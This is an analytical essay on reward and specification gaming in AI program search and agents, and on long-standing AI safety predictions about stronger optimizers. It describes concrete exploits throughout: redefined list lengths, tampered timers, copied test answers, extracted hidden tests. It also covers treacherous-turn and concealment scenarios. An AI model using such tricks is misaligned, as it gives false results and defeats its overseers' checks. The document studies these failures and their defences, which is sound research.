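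Exploits remained common after this screening. One user reported that the system had "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length". Python lets a program define its own kind of list and choose what number is returned as its length. Suppose an evaluator checks every point in a list and then uses the list's length as the score. A candidate could return ten valid points in a list whose length is set to 1,000, and it would score 1,000. A team can stop this by having the candidate write its points out as plain text, which can't carry a redefined length, and having a separate process read and count them.

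Another participant said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating". Users learned to start with a short exploratory run, see what the system exploited, change the set-up and restart. They got real results this way, including several published papers.

The study is qualitative and gives no rate of exploits, so "common" could mean one experiment in five or one in fifty. It also doesn't compare experiments with and without the critique agent. Users found the agent helpful, but Bäuerle and colleagues call the evidence for such aids limited. The agent's list contained only known exploits, so the ones it missed were probably less familiar. Both views predict this, one because an incomplete checklist is a testing fault, and the other because a search that gets around the checklist has moved to the next loophole.

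Some loopholes come from making an evaluator easier to search. One mathematician wanted to cut every edge of a geometric figure with as few hyperplanes (the higher-dimensional equivalent of flat planes) as possible. The search easily found a solution with *n* hyperplanes, then stalled because the score didn't show whether new attempts were getting closer to a solution with fewer. The mathematician asked about partial credit, but warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". The AlphaEvolve team suggested a high penalty for missed edges.

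The size of the penalty matters. Suppose the score is minus the number of hyperplanes, minus a penalty for each missed edge. With a penalty of 0.01, a candidate can drop one hyperplane, miss 50 edges and still gain half a point. With a penalty greater than *n*, no incomplete set can outscore the known complete set of *n* hyperplanes. The search can still use the score to compare incomplete sets, but the highest-scoring candidate must be complete.

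### A second agent that reads the candidates

The critique agent works before any candidate exists, whereas Vesper, the system described in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, checks candidates after the evaluator has scored them. A second AI agent reads each candidate's code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper bars suspected exploits from becoming parents, to keep later candidates from inheriting them.

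On the circle-packing task, the second agent flagged 7.8 per cent of the stronger generator's candidates in one setting and 16.6 per cent in another, where the generator could also look up earlier attempts in a database. It flagged none of the weaker generator's candidates.

The filter kept out the false scores above 10 billion, but it didn't lead to better packings. Across four pairs of settings that differed only in whether the filter was on, the best valid result was the same in one pair and lower with the filter in the other three. This may be partly because the inspections used some of the token budget. With the stronger generator, the search produced about a quarter fewer candidates with the filter on. Some of these differences may also be due to chance, since each setting had two runs.

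A much simpler check also worked. For the runs without the filter, the team discarded every score above 3 before reporting the best result. No valid packing can score that high. The 26 circles don't overlap and lie in a square of area 1, so their areas add up to at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all the circles are equal, so it can be at most √(26/π), or about 2.88. But an exploit that scored 2.7 would pass this check and look like a new record.

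The paper doesn't compare the second agent's verdicts with a person's, so its rates may include false alarms and omit exploits the agent missed. The second agent was also the weaker of the two models. In *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a similar auditing agent agreed with a human annotator on all eight verdicts, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small. An auditor that agreed only 70 per cent of the time would still agree on all eight about once in 17 tries.

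Even an accurate inspector may not stop the gaming, because the search favours the highest score. Suppose a run produces thirty exploits and the inspector has a 95 per cent chance of catching each, independently of the others. It will catch all thirty only 21 per cent of the time, and if it misses one with a score of 10 billion, the search will favour that exploit as a parent. In practice the misses are unlikely to be independent, since an inspector that misses a trick once will probably miss copies of it too.

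A search system can also filter parents without a second model. *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares three open-source systems, including ShinkaEvolve, which lets only programs that pass a correctness check become parents, and OpenEvolve, which has no such gate. The gate keeps a fast but wrong program from spreading only if the check detects the error, so it wouldn't stop programs like the kernels that passed with an answer left in memory.

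### Tests that the search doesn't see

Cheng and colleagues encountered gaming when they evolved code to detect failures in a group of cooperating AI agents. Some candidates scored higher by skipping a required stage. The researchers recommend testing on varied workloads, combining several measures such as correctness, efficiency and robustness, and adding adversarial tests, which try to break a candidate.

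They also used a language model to judge 420 records and estimate how often searches fail in different ways. About a third of the failures were programs that didn't run or exceeded their resources, and about half were searches that stopped making progress. The remaining sixth, roughly, were programs that ran but were flawed. Reward hacking is one of four kinds of flaw in that group, so it was a small share of the failures. It can still do more damage than the others, because a program that crashes can't get the top score.

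One of their case studies shows how to hold back test data. Cloud providers rent out *spot instances*, cheap machines that they can withdraw at any time, and the task was to use them as much as possible without missing a job's deadline. The team scored policies on 30 per cent of the availability records during the search, then reported results on the full set. The best policy saved 7 per cent more on average than the best published method.

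The full set presumably includes the records that the search had used, which can inflate the result. If, for example, the policy had gained 12 per cent on those records, an average gain of 7 per cent would mean a gain of less than 5 per cent on the rest. In a separate test, a search run on only one pattern of availability produced policies that did worse on other workloads.

Held-out tests expose a program that has stored the answers to the visible tests, but not one that has doctored the clock, because the clock then gives a false time on any input. They also lose their value if the team looks at the held-out results after every repair and keeps whichever version does best, because the team is then selecting on those tests too.

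Combining several measures into one score can fail if a program can make up for a loss on one measure with a gain on another. In another of the case studies, the program reorders a table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier work. Half the score is the share of work reused, and the other half is 1/(1 + running time in seconds). Suppose a good program reuses 70 per cent and takes one second. It scores 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60. A program that returns the table unchanged takes almost no time, so with 30 per cent reuse it would score about 0.15 + 0.50 = 0.65. This did not happen in the experiment, where the search found a program that kept the reuse rate and ran three times as fast. But requiring a minimum reuse rate would be safer than averaging reuse and speed.

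Cheng and colleagues are optimistic about their field partly because many of its checks are easy, such as confirming that a load balancer schedules every task. The transaction-scheduling evaluator that Oved and colleagues examined lacked almost exactly that check. One line of code could have prevented the exploit, which supports the view that gaming is a testing fault, but the case also shows that people can overlook even easy checks.

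Benchmarks for AI agents have similar faults. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 219 of them in ten benchmarks. However, repeated patching cut the share of exploitable tasks on four of those benchmarks from nearly 100 per cent to under 10 per cent.

### What a proof settles

For some targets, a formal proof can replace testing. Georgiev and colleagues did this for a version of the Kakeya problem. The simplest form uses a grid whose coordinates run from 0 to *q* − 1 and wrap around, for a prime *q*. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and mathematicians want sets with as few points as possible. When *q* is 3, for example, the two-dimensional grid has nine points, each line has three, and there are four directions.

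A computer can check a set for individual values of *q*, but it can't check every *q* this way. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. Google's Deep Think system then proved that the construction works and derived a formula for its size. Finally, AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system, translated the proof into Lean, a language precise enough for a small, widely used program to check every step of a proof.

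When Lean checks a proof this way, nobody has to trust AlphaEvolve, Deep Think or AlphaProof. If the construction failed for some untested *q*, or the argument had a gap, Lean would reject the proof. Requiring such a proof would also have exposed the olympiad tiling programs, which were unreliable on the grid sizes nobody scored.

Lean doesn't check whether the statement is the one people had in mind. Suppose a team asks for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof is trivial. The statement also has to require that the output contains the same items as the input. A theorem can also be useless if its assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from them. Somebody therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, although these are usually much shorter than the proof.

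Speed has to be measured on real hardware, so a kernel proven correct could still tamper with the clock to appear faster than it is.

A proof also cannot show that a result is useful. Systems researchers usually score candidates in a simulator, and a theorem about the simulator does not establish that the simulator matches a real network. In mathematics, Bäuerle and colleagues worry that an opaque thousand-line program can answer a question without advancing anyone's understanding.

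Correctness also cannot always be proved. Cheng and colleagues give the example of database query plans, the steps a database follows to answer a question. No general method can decide whether an arbitrarily modified plan still gives the same answers. But certain changes, such as joining tables in a different order, are known to be safe, so a team can confine the search to those. AlphaDev's developers made a similar trade when they restricted its programs so that a shorter set of tests would be complete.

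### Which repairs hold

A repair that makes an exploit impossible is much more useful than one that makes it rare. In the earlier calculation, a run of 100,000 candidates had a 63 per cent chance of finding an exploit. If a repair makes exploits ten times rarer, that chance falls to under 10 per cent, but a run of a million candidates from the same generator brings it back to 63 per cent.

| Repair | Effect | What can still go wrong |
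|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | removes false claims of correctness | a wrong statement, a false timing, a useless result |
| Results passed on as plain text and counted separately | removes redefined data types | the evaluator counts the wrong thing |
| Oracle limited to "yes" or "no" | removed replies that gave away the function | the oracle's answers can be wrong |
| Held-out tests | expose stored answers and other overfitting | exploits that work on any test |
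| Second agent that reads candidates | lowers the frequency | exploits that the agent doesn't recognize |
| Critique agent that reads the set-up | probably lowers the frequency | exploits missing from its list |

The first three repairs limit what a candidate can submit or learn, and if implemented correctly, they work however long the search runs. The two agents have to recognize a trick to stop it, and a longer search produces more tricks that they might miss.

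The evidence that repairs never end is less direct than it may seem. After Sakana closed the memory exploit, the remaining high scores came from tasks that had been faulty from the start. CUDA-L1's diagonal-matrix task had also been faulty from the start, and it still produced a 64-fold speed-up after the team fixed the timer. These cases show that an evaluator can have several faults at once, but not that repairs create new faults or that there will always be more. The mathematicians' repeated restarts come closer to showing one loophole after another, but Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many repairs a typical problem needed or how often the last repair stopped the gaming.

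A repair can end the gaming when a team can state the target completely, as with a valid packing or a correct sorting routine. When the target is speed on real hardware or performance in a real data centre, the evaluator has to rely on measurements and samples. The team can protect the clock from tampering and add workloads, but it can't show that it has closed every loophole.

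## What was predicted about stronger optimizers, and when?

The idea that a search moves from one closed loophole to the next is about a decade older than AlphaEvolve. It belongs to a larger prediction about stronger optimizers that several writers developed over many years. People often cite the prediction as a single statement, but it contains five claims, and some could be true while others are false:

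1. Optimizing a proxy separates it from the target.
2. The gap grows with optimization strength.
3. Closing one loophole leads to the next.
4. Capable systems game knowingly and hide it.
5. In a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, the result is catastrophic.

None of the texts lists the claims this way, and some of the writers hold only the first few.

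### The texts

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building AIs that learn to recognize happiness in people's faces and then try to produce it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objected in print in 2008 that such an AI might fill the reachable universe with microscopic smiley faces.

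In *Edge instantiation*, a page last edited in March 2016, Yudkowsky explains that the faces would be so small because an AI maximizing the number of smiles has to make each one tiny. He credits the general point to the AI researcher Stuart Russell: a system that maximizes one thing tends to push anything left unconstrained to an extreme.

In a similar exchange at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should try to keep improving at compressing its sensory data. He expected this to lead it to science and art. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI could more easily meet this goal by building a device that encrypts a long string of 1s, so that it looks random, and then reveals the key. Data that had seemed impossible to compress would shrink to almost nothing, and the AI could repeat this forever. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* uses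 the exchange to show how designers go wrong by picking the best of the options they have thought of when the AI picks from a larger set.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the name *perverse instantiation* to cases where an AI satisfies its stated goal in a way that violates its makers' intentions. In his example, an AI told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into a permanent grin. If its makers forbid it to interfere with the muscles directly, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. If they ask for happiness instead, it implants electrodes in people's pleasure centres. The same chapter describes the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once nobody can correct it.

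Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, Paul Christiano and others then wrote about such problems in more detail on Arbital, a website active from about 2015 to 2017, according to LessWrong's *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence*.

In June 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues brought the subject to a wider audience in machine learning with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. One of their five problems was reward hacking, as when a cleaning robot switches off its vision so that it sees no mess. They noted that agents already exploited bugs in video games, and they expected the problem to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex. But they also thought developers of simple systems could often find and fix a bad reward easily.

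Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case with a different emphasis in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the smile stories, the AI pursues the goal its makers wrote down, and the goal is wrong. They argue in the book that developers can't even choose the goal, because training produces drives that fit the training signal only loosely. Evolution similarly gave people a taste for sugar, which they now satisfy with artificial sweeteners. A search loop with a faulty evaluator resembles the smile stories more closely than it does the book's argument.

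### The gap and its growth

Claim 1 is the least controversial. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Amodei's group all accept some form of it, and it is close to Goodhart's law of 1975 as Manheim and Garrabrant quote it.

Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* combines Goodhart's law with the *optimizer's curse*, the term in decision analysis for how noise in estimates affects a choice. Suppose five actions are worth $10 each, and the estimates of their value have a standard deviation of $2. Five others are worth −$20 each, with a standard deviation of $100. Anyone who picks the highest of the ten estimates will choose a bad action about 90 per cent of the time. The AI in this argument chooses badly because it looks for unusually high scores, which are often errors, and not because it wishes to harm anyone.

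None of this depends on superintelligence, so evidence from AlphaEvolve is directly relevant. A series of hard searches against inexact evaluators would count against claim 1 if the winning solutions passed full, independent checks. AlphaDev's decoding routine comes closest so far. It has no reported exploit even though its test was very incomplete, but such a test can't rule one out. The cap sets and sorting routines are not counterexamples, because their correctness checks were exact.

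The argument for claim 2 is that a more powerful AI searches a larger space, so it can find smaller loopholes and get more out of minor flaws. Weaker systems should then have the same problem in a milder form, and Yudkowsky calls edge instantiation "much less severe for nonadvanced agents". A team could test claim 2 by keeping a faulty evaluator fixed and running increasingly strong searches against it. If the gap between score and true value stayed flat or shrank across several kinds of fault, that would be evidence against the claim.

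But a growing gap wouldn't fully confirm the prediction either. Arbital acknowledges that nobody had yet convincingly written out the conditions under which the curse applies. It also cites the bell-curve case described earlier, which Scott Garrabrant noticed, where the gap grows but a longer search still finds better options. Theorems by Kwa and colleagues supplied some of the missing conditions in 2024, years after the prediction.

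### The next loophole

Bostrom's smiling example already contains claim 3, since each new instruction leads to another perverse solution. In Yudkowsky's version, an AI told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because more water means a higher score. When its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds machines that build other machines to do the carrying. If its makers instead give it a score of 1 for four buckets or more and 0 for anything less, extra water earns nothing. But the AI can still raise its certainty of scoring 1 from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by using machines to keep refilling the cauldron, which floods the workshop again.

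This pattern is usually called the *nearest unblocked strategy*. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* points out that the behaviour people ban probably scored very well. Close variants are then likely to score well too, and some will fall just outside the ban.

The argument applies only when the search keeps looking for whatever scores highest, the domain is too complicated for anyone to list all the variants, and nobody can define the target exactly. Tic-tac-toe fails the second condition. If a program may not play in the centre, anyone can check the other eight squares and see that none of them works almost like the centre. Chess is too big to check this way, but it fails the third condition because a program can recognize checkmate exactly, so nobody has to keep patching the definition of a win.

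Both exceptions appeared in the Arbital discussions long before they were needed to explain the results of AlphaDev or FunSearch. The absence of fake sorting routines and cap sets therefore neither contradicts nor supports claim 3.

Christiano found the reasoning basically sound but doubted that sensible people would run into the problem. He thought that maximizing an explicit score, with a penalty added for each known bad solution, was a hopeless design for any goal that people can't define. Program search often works much like this. Its users can tolerate the design because their situation is much easier than the one he and Yudkowsky were discussing: they can define most of what they want and discard a bad program.

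Claim 3 is also weaker than the claim that repairs never end. Yudkowsky writes that edge instantiation resists most simple patches, but he says explicitly that he does not mean it is unsolvable. Arbital suggests searching only within a conservative boundary around approved options, instead of searching everything except a list of forbidden ones. Georgiev and colleagues made repairs of this kind when they limited the oracle to "yes" or "no" and recommended step functions for the overlap problem. If such a repair works, that doesn't count against claim 3, because the claim's proponents recommended this kind of repair.

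Claim 3 allows patches to work for a long time on weaker systems, until the search has more options. A fair test would therefore need a target that nobody can state completely and an evaluator with a few simple prohibitions. If much stronger searches repeatedly found no new exploit under those conditions, the claim would look wrong.

### Hidden gaming and catastrophe

Claim 4 applies only to a system that can predict how its developers will react. Arbital's *Context disaster* illustrates this with a fable about an AI that its programmers train to produce smiles. At first it can do so only by performing its tasks well. Once it controls some simple robots, it discovers tickling, and the programmers change its goal to exclude that. Later it works out that heroin would produce far more of what it counts as happiness. It remembers how the programmers responded to the tickling, so it gives nobody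 heroin and behaves as reassuringly as it can until nobody can change its goal.

In the fable, a weak AI cheats openly and a stronger one hides its intentions. The story therefore fits both an AI that cheats openly and one that behaves perfectly. The philosopher John Danaher objected that, by this logic, no amount of testing could rule out a treacherous turn.

Yudkowsky agreed about short-term behaviour. He compared the AI to a stranger who promises somebody a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a deal that would let a con man steal ten billion. Handing over five-dollar bills on Tuesday would not show that the stranger was honest, because a con man would do the same. But he accepted other kinds of evidence, such as a log of the AI's thoughts that records its first intention to hide something before it can conceal that intention.

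Evidence against claim 4 could still come from capable systems that recognize a fault in their evaluator and know that their developers would object to its use. If trustworthy records of their reasoning repeatedly showed no plan to exploit the fault or conceal anything, the claim would be much weaker. Good test results alone would not be enough to weaken it this way.

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares take claim 5 seriously, and the 2025 book makes it the central thesis. *Concrete Problems* makes its case without that claim. Claim 5 also needs premises that no evaluator fault can establish. One is the *orthogonality thesis*, that an AI can be extremely intelligent and still pursue almost any goal. Another is that human values are too complex for a simple formula. A third is that the AI is powerful enough that people can't stop it.

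Yudkowsky's account of weaker systems makes claim 5 especially hard to test. He writes that the relevant mistakes might not appear in early systems, or might appear in harmless forms that people easily patch, leading them to believe they have learned to handle the problem. Both a clean record and a long list of repaired loopholes would therefore fit claim 5. A superintelligence that pursued an imperfect measure and did no harm would be direct evidence against it, but nobody wants to risk that experiment. Indirect evidence could come from his proposed remedies, such as an AI that optimizes only mildly or avoids large effects on the world. If one of them kept working as systems became much more capable, catastrophe would look less likely.

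### What evolutionary computation had already seen

Researchers who evolved programs and simulated animals had seen proxy gaming well before most of these texts appeared. The collection by Lehman and colleagues, which includes the empty-list and deleted-files cases, was published in 2018, but some of its stories are much older.

In 1994, Karl Sims published work in which he evolved virtual creatures made of jointed blocks in a simulated physical world. He wanted them to travel over land, so he selected for speed, hoping for legs or snake-like movements. Evolution produced tall, stiff creatures that fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which turns into speed as it falls, and some creatures added a somersault to keep going. Sims dealt with this by letting each creature fall and settle before he measured its movement. The creatures had exploited a specification loophole,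 because the simulator measured speed correctly but a creature could reach high speed in a short trial without being able to walk.

Charles Ofria's experiment is closer to claims 3 and 4. It used Avida, a system in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. Programs could speed up their copying by performing certain calculations. Ofria wanted to study how programs cope with harmful mutations, so he needed to keep them from copying faster. After every mutation, the system paused and measured the new program in a separate test environment. If the new program copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

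The copying rate stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved not to copy themselves when they received those inputs, so the test did not measure how fast they copied themselves elsewhere. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator.

Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. This slowed the rise in the rate but did not stop it, because programs now performed the helpful calculations only some of the time. A program that did so half the time had a 50 per cent chance of getting through the test, and could still benefit afterwards. His third repair, which worked, was to track copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and remove any program that became faster than its ancestors.

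These programs had no awareness of being tested, yet mutation and selection were enough to make two repairs fail and to produce behaviour that looked harmless only during the test. Different behaviour under test therefore doesn't show that a system knows what it is doing, which claim 4 requires. The episode also fits claim 3 only partly, because the third repair ended the problem, and we can't tell from it whether that repair would have held against a stronger search.

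Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018, and by 2020 it had grown to about sixty. One of the oldest examples comes from Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s to invent and improve its own rules of thumb. Eurisko credited rules that helped produce valuable discoveries. One rule gained a high rating by adding its name to the credits of discoveries other rules had made.

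Krakovna's list shows that gaming happens in very different kinds of systems. It can't show how often gaming happens or whether it has become more frequent, because people don't submit searches in which no gaming occurred.

### Which came first

| Date | Warning or prediction | Recorded case |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Wiener on the purpose put into a machine | |
| early 1980s | | Eurisko's rule takes credit for other rules' work |
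| 1994 | | Sims's creatures fall over instead of walking |
| 2002 | | an evolved circuit picks up a radio signal |
| 2008–2009 | Yudkowsky on smiley faces and on Schmidhuber's goal | |
| 2014 | Bostrom on perverse instantiation and the treacherous turn | |
| 2015–2017 | Arbital; *Concrete Problems* | |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky and Soares's book | kernels that reuse answers in memory; AlphaEvolve's exploits |

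AI safety writers generalized claim 1 from known cases, and some of them said so. Bostrom's book and *Concrete Problems* both mention the 2002 circuit that was supposed to generate its own regular signal but instead picked one up from nearby computers. Wiener's warning is older than every recorded case in the table, but it is much less specific.

Claim 2 was a real forecast because it came before systematic measurements, such as the 2022 study of reward-model overoptimization. The early cases showed that weak optimizers could game a measure, but not that stronger ones would do it more.

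Claim 3 was partly a prediction and partly a description of something already observed. Sims had to repair a fitness function twenty years before Bostrom's book, so the need for such repairs was familiar. But a single repair like his could not show that patches that hold for a weak system fail for a stronger one.

When Claim 4 was made in 2014, no AI could explain in words how it planned to fool its evaluator. About eleven years later, AlphaEvolve's generator wrote down its plan to manipulate the guards, but it did not try to hide the plan. Ofria's programs did hide their speed from a test, but without knowing what they were doing. Neither case combines the deliberate planning and the concealment that the claim describes.

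Claim 5 goes beyond anything yet seen, because nobody has built a superintelligence.

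## Has gaming grown as systems became stronger?

According to claim 2, the gap between score and true value grows with optimization strength. Developers can strengthen a search by testing more candidates or by using a more capable model to propose them. More optimization against one fixed, faulty score usually widens the gap, but more capable models have gamed their evaluators more in some tests and less in others, at least partly because developers trained them differently.

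### Optimizing harder against one score

Some of the best measurements come from reward models, the networks that grade a language model's answers. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then optimize the language model for high grades. Asking people again at every stage would be expensive, so for *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used 100,000 of its choices to train and test smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then optimize answers against a proxy and compute the gold model's score at any point.

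In the simplest method, best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The team measured how far this moves the output away from the original model's with

*d* = √(ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*),

and found that the gold score follows

*d*(α − β*d*),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gold score starts at 0, rises while *d* is small, and falls once *d* exceeds α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, it peaks at 1.00 when the model writes about 150 answers. It is 0.95 with 1,000 answers and 0.66 with 60,000, and it would be back at 0 with around 24 million. The proxy score rises the whole time.

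The researchers worked out the formula from data with up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula. This strongly supports claim 2 where strength means more candidates, although the "true" value here is only another model's grade.

Later work mostly agrees. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated this kind of experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and a formula that accounts for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation. They write that the true reward can level off or fall under heavy optimization.

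But training on a flawed grader doesn't always lead to gaming. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a small language model trained on grades from a deliberately biased judge, such as one that prefers answers that praise themselves. With two of the biases, the biased grade kept rising after an unbiased grade had stalled or started to fall. Two other settings produced no gaming, and gaming began at very different times in the settings where it did appear.

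Some of the gap in such measurements also comes from selection noise. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports on GEPA, a search loop that evolves prompts. On a task that sorts banking questions by topic, the winner's score was 12.7 points too high when the loop scored candidates on 64 examples, and 5.2 points too high with 256. The real gain was no smaller with 64 examples. A team that looked only at the gap might mistake this noise for gaming, although no candidate had exploited anything.

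### Larger networks and sudden shifts

The OpenAI researchers also optimized two language models, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, against the same proxy. They had expected the larger one to over-optimize faster. The larger model started with better answers and gained less from the optimization, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both, and the gold score peaked at almost the same *d*. This result does not support claim 2 where strength means ability, but it is limited evidence because the models differed in size by only a factor of five.

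Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, got a different result. They trained agents by reinforcement learning in four simulations, using nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards, and varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. With five of the proxies, larger networks did worse on the true reward, and with four of those five the drop was sudden:

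| Simulation | Fault in the proxy | True reward drops | Sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | too small a penalty for acceleration | no | no |
| Traffic | too small a penalty for lane changes | yes | yes |
| Traffic | average speed instead of commuting time | yes | yes |
| Traffic | speed measured only near a junction | yes | yes |
| Epidemic | too small a penalty for illness | no | no |
| Epidemic | political cost left out | yes | yes |
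| Video game | too little weight on smooth movement | no | no |
| Video game | penalty for shooting | no | no |
| Insulin dosing | health risk instead of cost to the patient | yes | no |

In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled cars merging onto a motorway. The goal was a short average commute, but the proxy reward was for high average speed. Small networks learned to merge with little disruption. Networks above a certain size learned to stop the car on the ramp and never merge. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the motorway did not have to slow down, but the passengers on the ramp never arrived. Testing only the small networks would not have revealed this problem.

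Not all five cases are clearly gaming. The larger insulin networks reduced the patient's health risk more effectively, which is what the proxy rewarded, and only a patient who cares more about money would object. In the video game, by contrast, some agents got a high reward from a bug that held their plane still at the start of the level, even though Pan and colleagues report no overall misalignment from the penalty for shooting.

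The video game result also depends on how optimizer strength is measured. When the proxy reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward. More training steps did lower it, after an initial period in which both rewards improved.

### Program search with one evaluator

The cleanest test of claim 2 for algorithm discovery would keep one faulty evaluator and vary only the search. Oved and colleagues come close to such a test for the number of candidates, since their worst scheduling exploit was so rare that a smaller search could miss it.

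There is less evidence comparing generators, and the results don't all agree. Gemini 2.5 Flash produced no audited winner with the scheduling exploit, and in circle packing only the stronger model detectably gamed the evaluator, but Stroebl and colleagues found more false passes among weaker models. These results are compatible if a better programmer makes fewer ordinary mistakes that happen to pass a test but can also build exploits that a worse programmer couldn't get to work.

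Gallego ran Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in the same simple loop on kernel tasks. A new kernel replaced the old one only if it scored higher on the visible problem sizes, and Gallego tested the final kernel on a hidden size. He never prompted the models to game the tests, but he describes kernels that branch on the problem size and others fitted too closely to the visible tests. The design is close to the right one, but all three models are near the top of the field, so even a large difference between them would reveal little about how gaming changes from weak models to strong ones.

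*SpecBench* (2026) shows another difficulty with ranking models by how much they game, since the order depends on whether one measures frequency or severity. On kernel tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex gamed least often, in 70.5 per cent of cases, and Claude Opus 4.5 most often, in 84.0 per cent. But GPT-5.1-Codex had the largest average gap between its visible score and its real performance.

The rates are also unstable. The researchers tried an intervention called retrospection with its setting *p* at 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2, and the gaming rate across all models was 81.6, 61.5 and 79.9 per cent respectively. If such a small change in one setting can move the rate by about 20 points, a difference of 13.5 points between two models may not mean much.

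Most papers on program search could not show whether gaming has grown. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 systems that evolve code or settings for recommendation and ranking. How much results varied between runs on a sealed test set was not reported for any of them.

Newer systems also give their generators more freedom. Cheng and colleagues warn that gaming becomes more likely when a model is allowed to rewrite a whole program. One of their tasks was to spread work evenly across the specialized parts of a language model, called experts. A candidate program achieved an excellent balance by giving 97 per cent of the experts zero weight. In another task, an undefined memory limit raised an error, which the program caught before continuing without any limit. AlphaEvolve has both better models and more freedom than FunSearch, so comparing the two systems can't separate the effects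 of these differences.

### Agents on research tasks

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, running code and reading the results. Agents resemble the general optimizers in the predictions more closely than search loops do, and researchers have tested them more often.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 gamed 0.7 per cent of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. Gaming was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of about 30 per cent. On one RE-Bench task, o3 gamed every run.

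Its methods were similar to those seen in the kernel searches. When asked for a fast kernel, o3 wrote code that searched the running program for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already calculated, and returned it. The code also disabled the command that makes the timer wait for the GPU to finish.

The 43-fold difference came from the same model on two benchmarks, so comparing different models across benchmarks can be misleading. METR suggests that o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made it easier to bypass and may have put the idea in the model's context. The tasks were also harder, and the software around the model was different.

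METR had the impression that o3 gamed substantially more often than earlier models, but it had not measured this. Better detection could create the same impression even if the models hadn't changed, because the number of cases found depends on the method. On a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared looking for unusually high scores with having a language model read the transcripts for suspicious behavior. Both methods found the same two cases of gaming, the language model alone found two more, and the score check alone found one more.

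A year later, the amount of gaming had become large enough to spoil a measurement. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. The answer depended on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated:

| Cheating attempts count as | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
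|---|---|---|
| failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| nothing, because METR discards them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| successes | over 270 hours | outside the range the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR doesn't consider any of them robust. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

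Sol's detected cheating rate was the highest of any public model METR had evaluated with the same agent software. This fits claim 2, since Sol is much newer and more capable than o3. But METR also believes that Sol's software and research abilities are not significantly beyond those of the best other models, so ability alone probably doesn't explain why its rate was the highest. METR says the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect these rates. METR also had access to Sol's *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, which can make cheating easier to recognize.

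### Tasks with no honest solution

*EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested several generations of models on one benchmark. Agents received 154 hard programming problems in a folder that also contained the test cases and test script. An agent could solve the problem, copy the expected answers into its program, or edit the tests. Across seven models from Anthropic and OpenAI, gaming showed no significant trend over time. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, gaming fell as ability rose.

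Nine of the problems were faulty. One asked for any pair of numbers that met certain conditions. In a sample case, a huge number of pairs were valid but the test accepted only (20250126, 1), so an agent could hardly pass without copying the answer. OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5, stored test answers in its program on 4 of the 9 faulty problems and on only 1 of the 145 sound ones.

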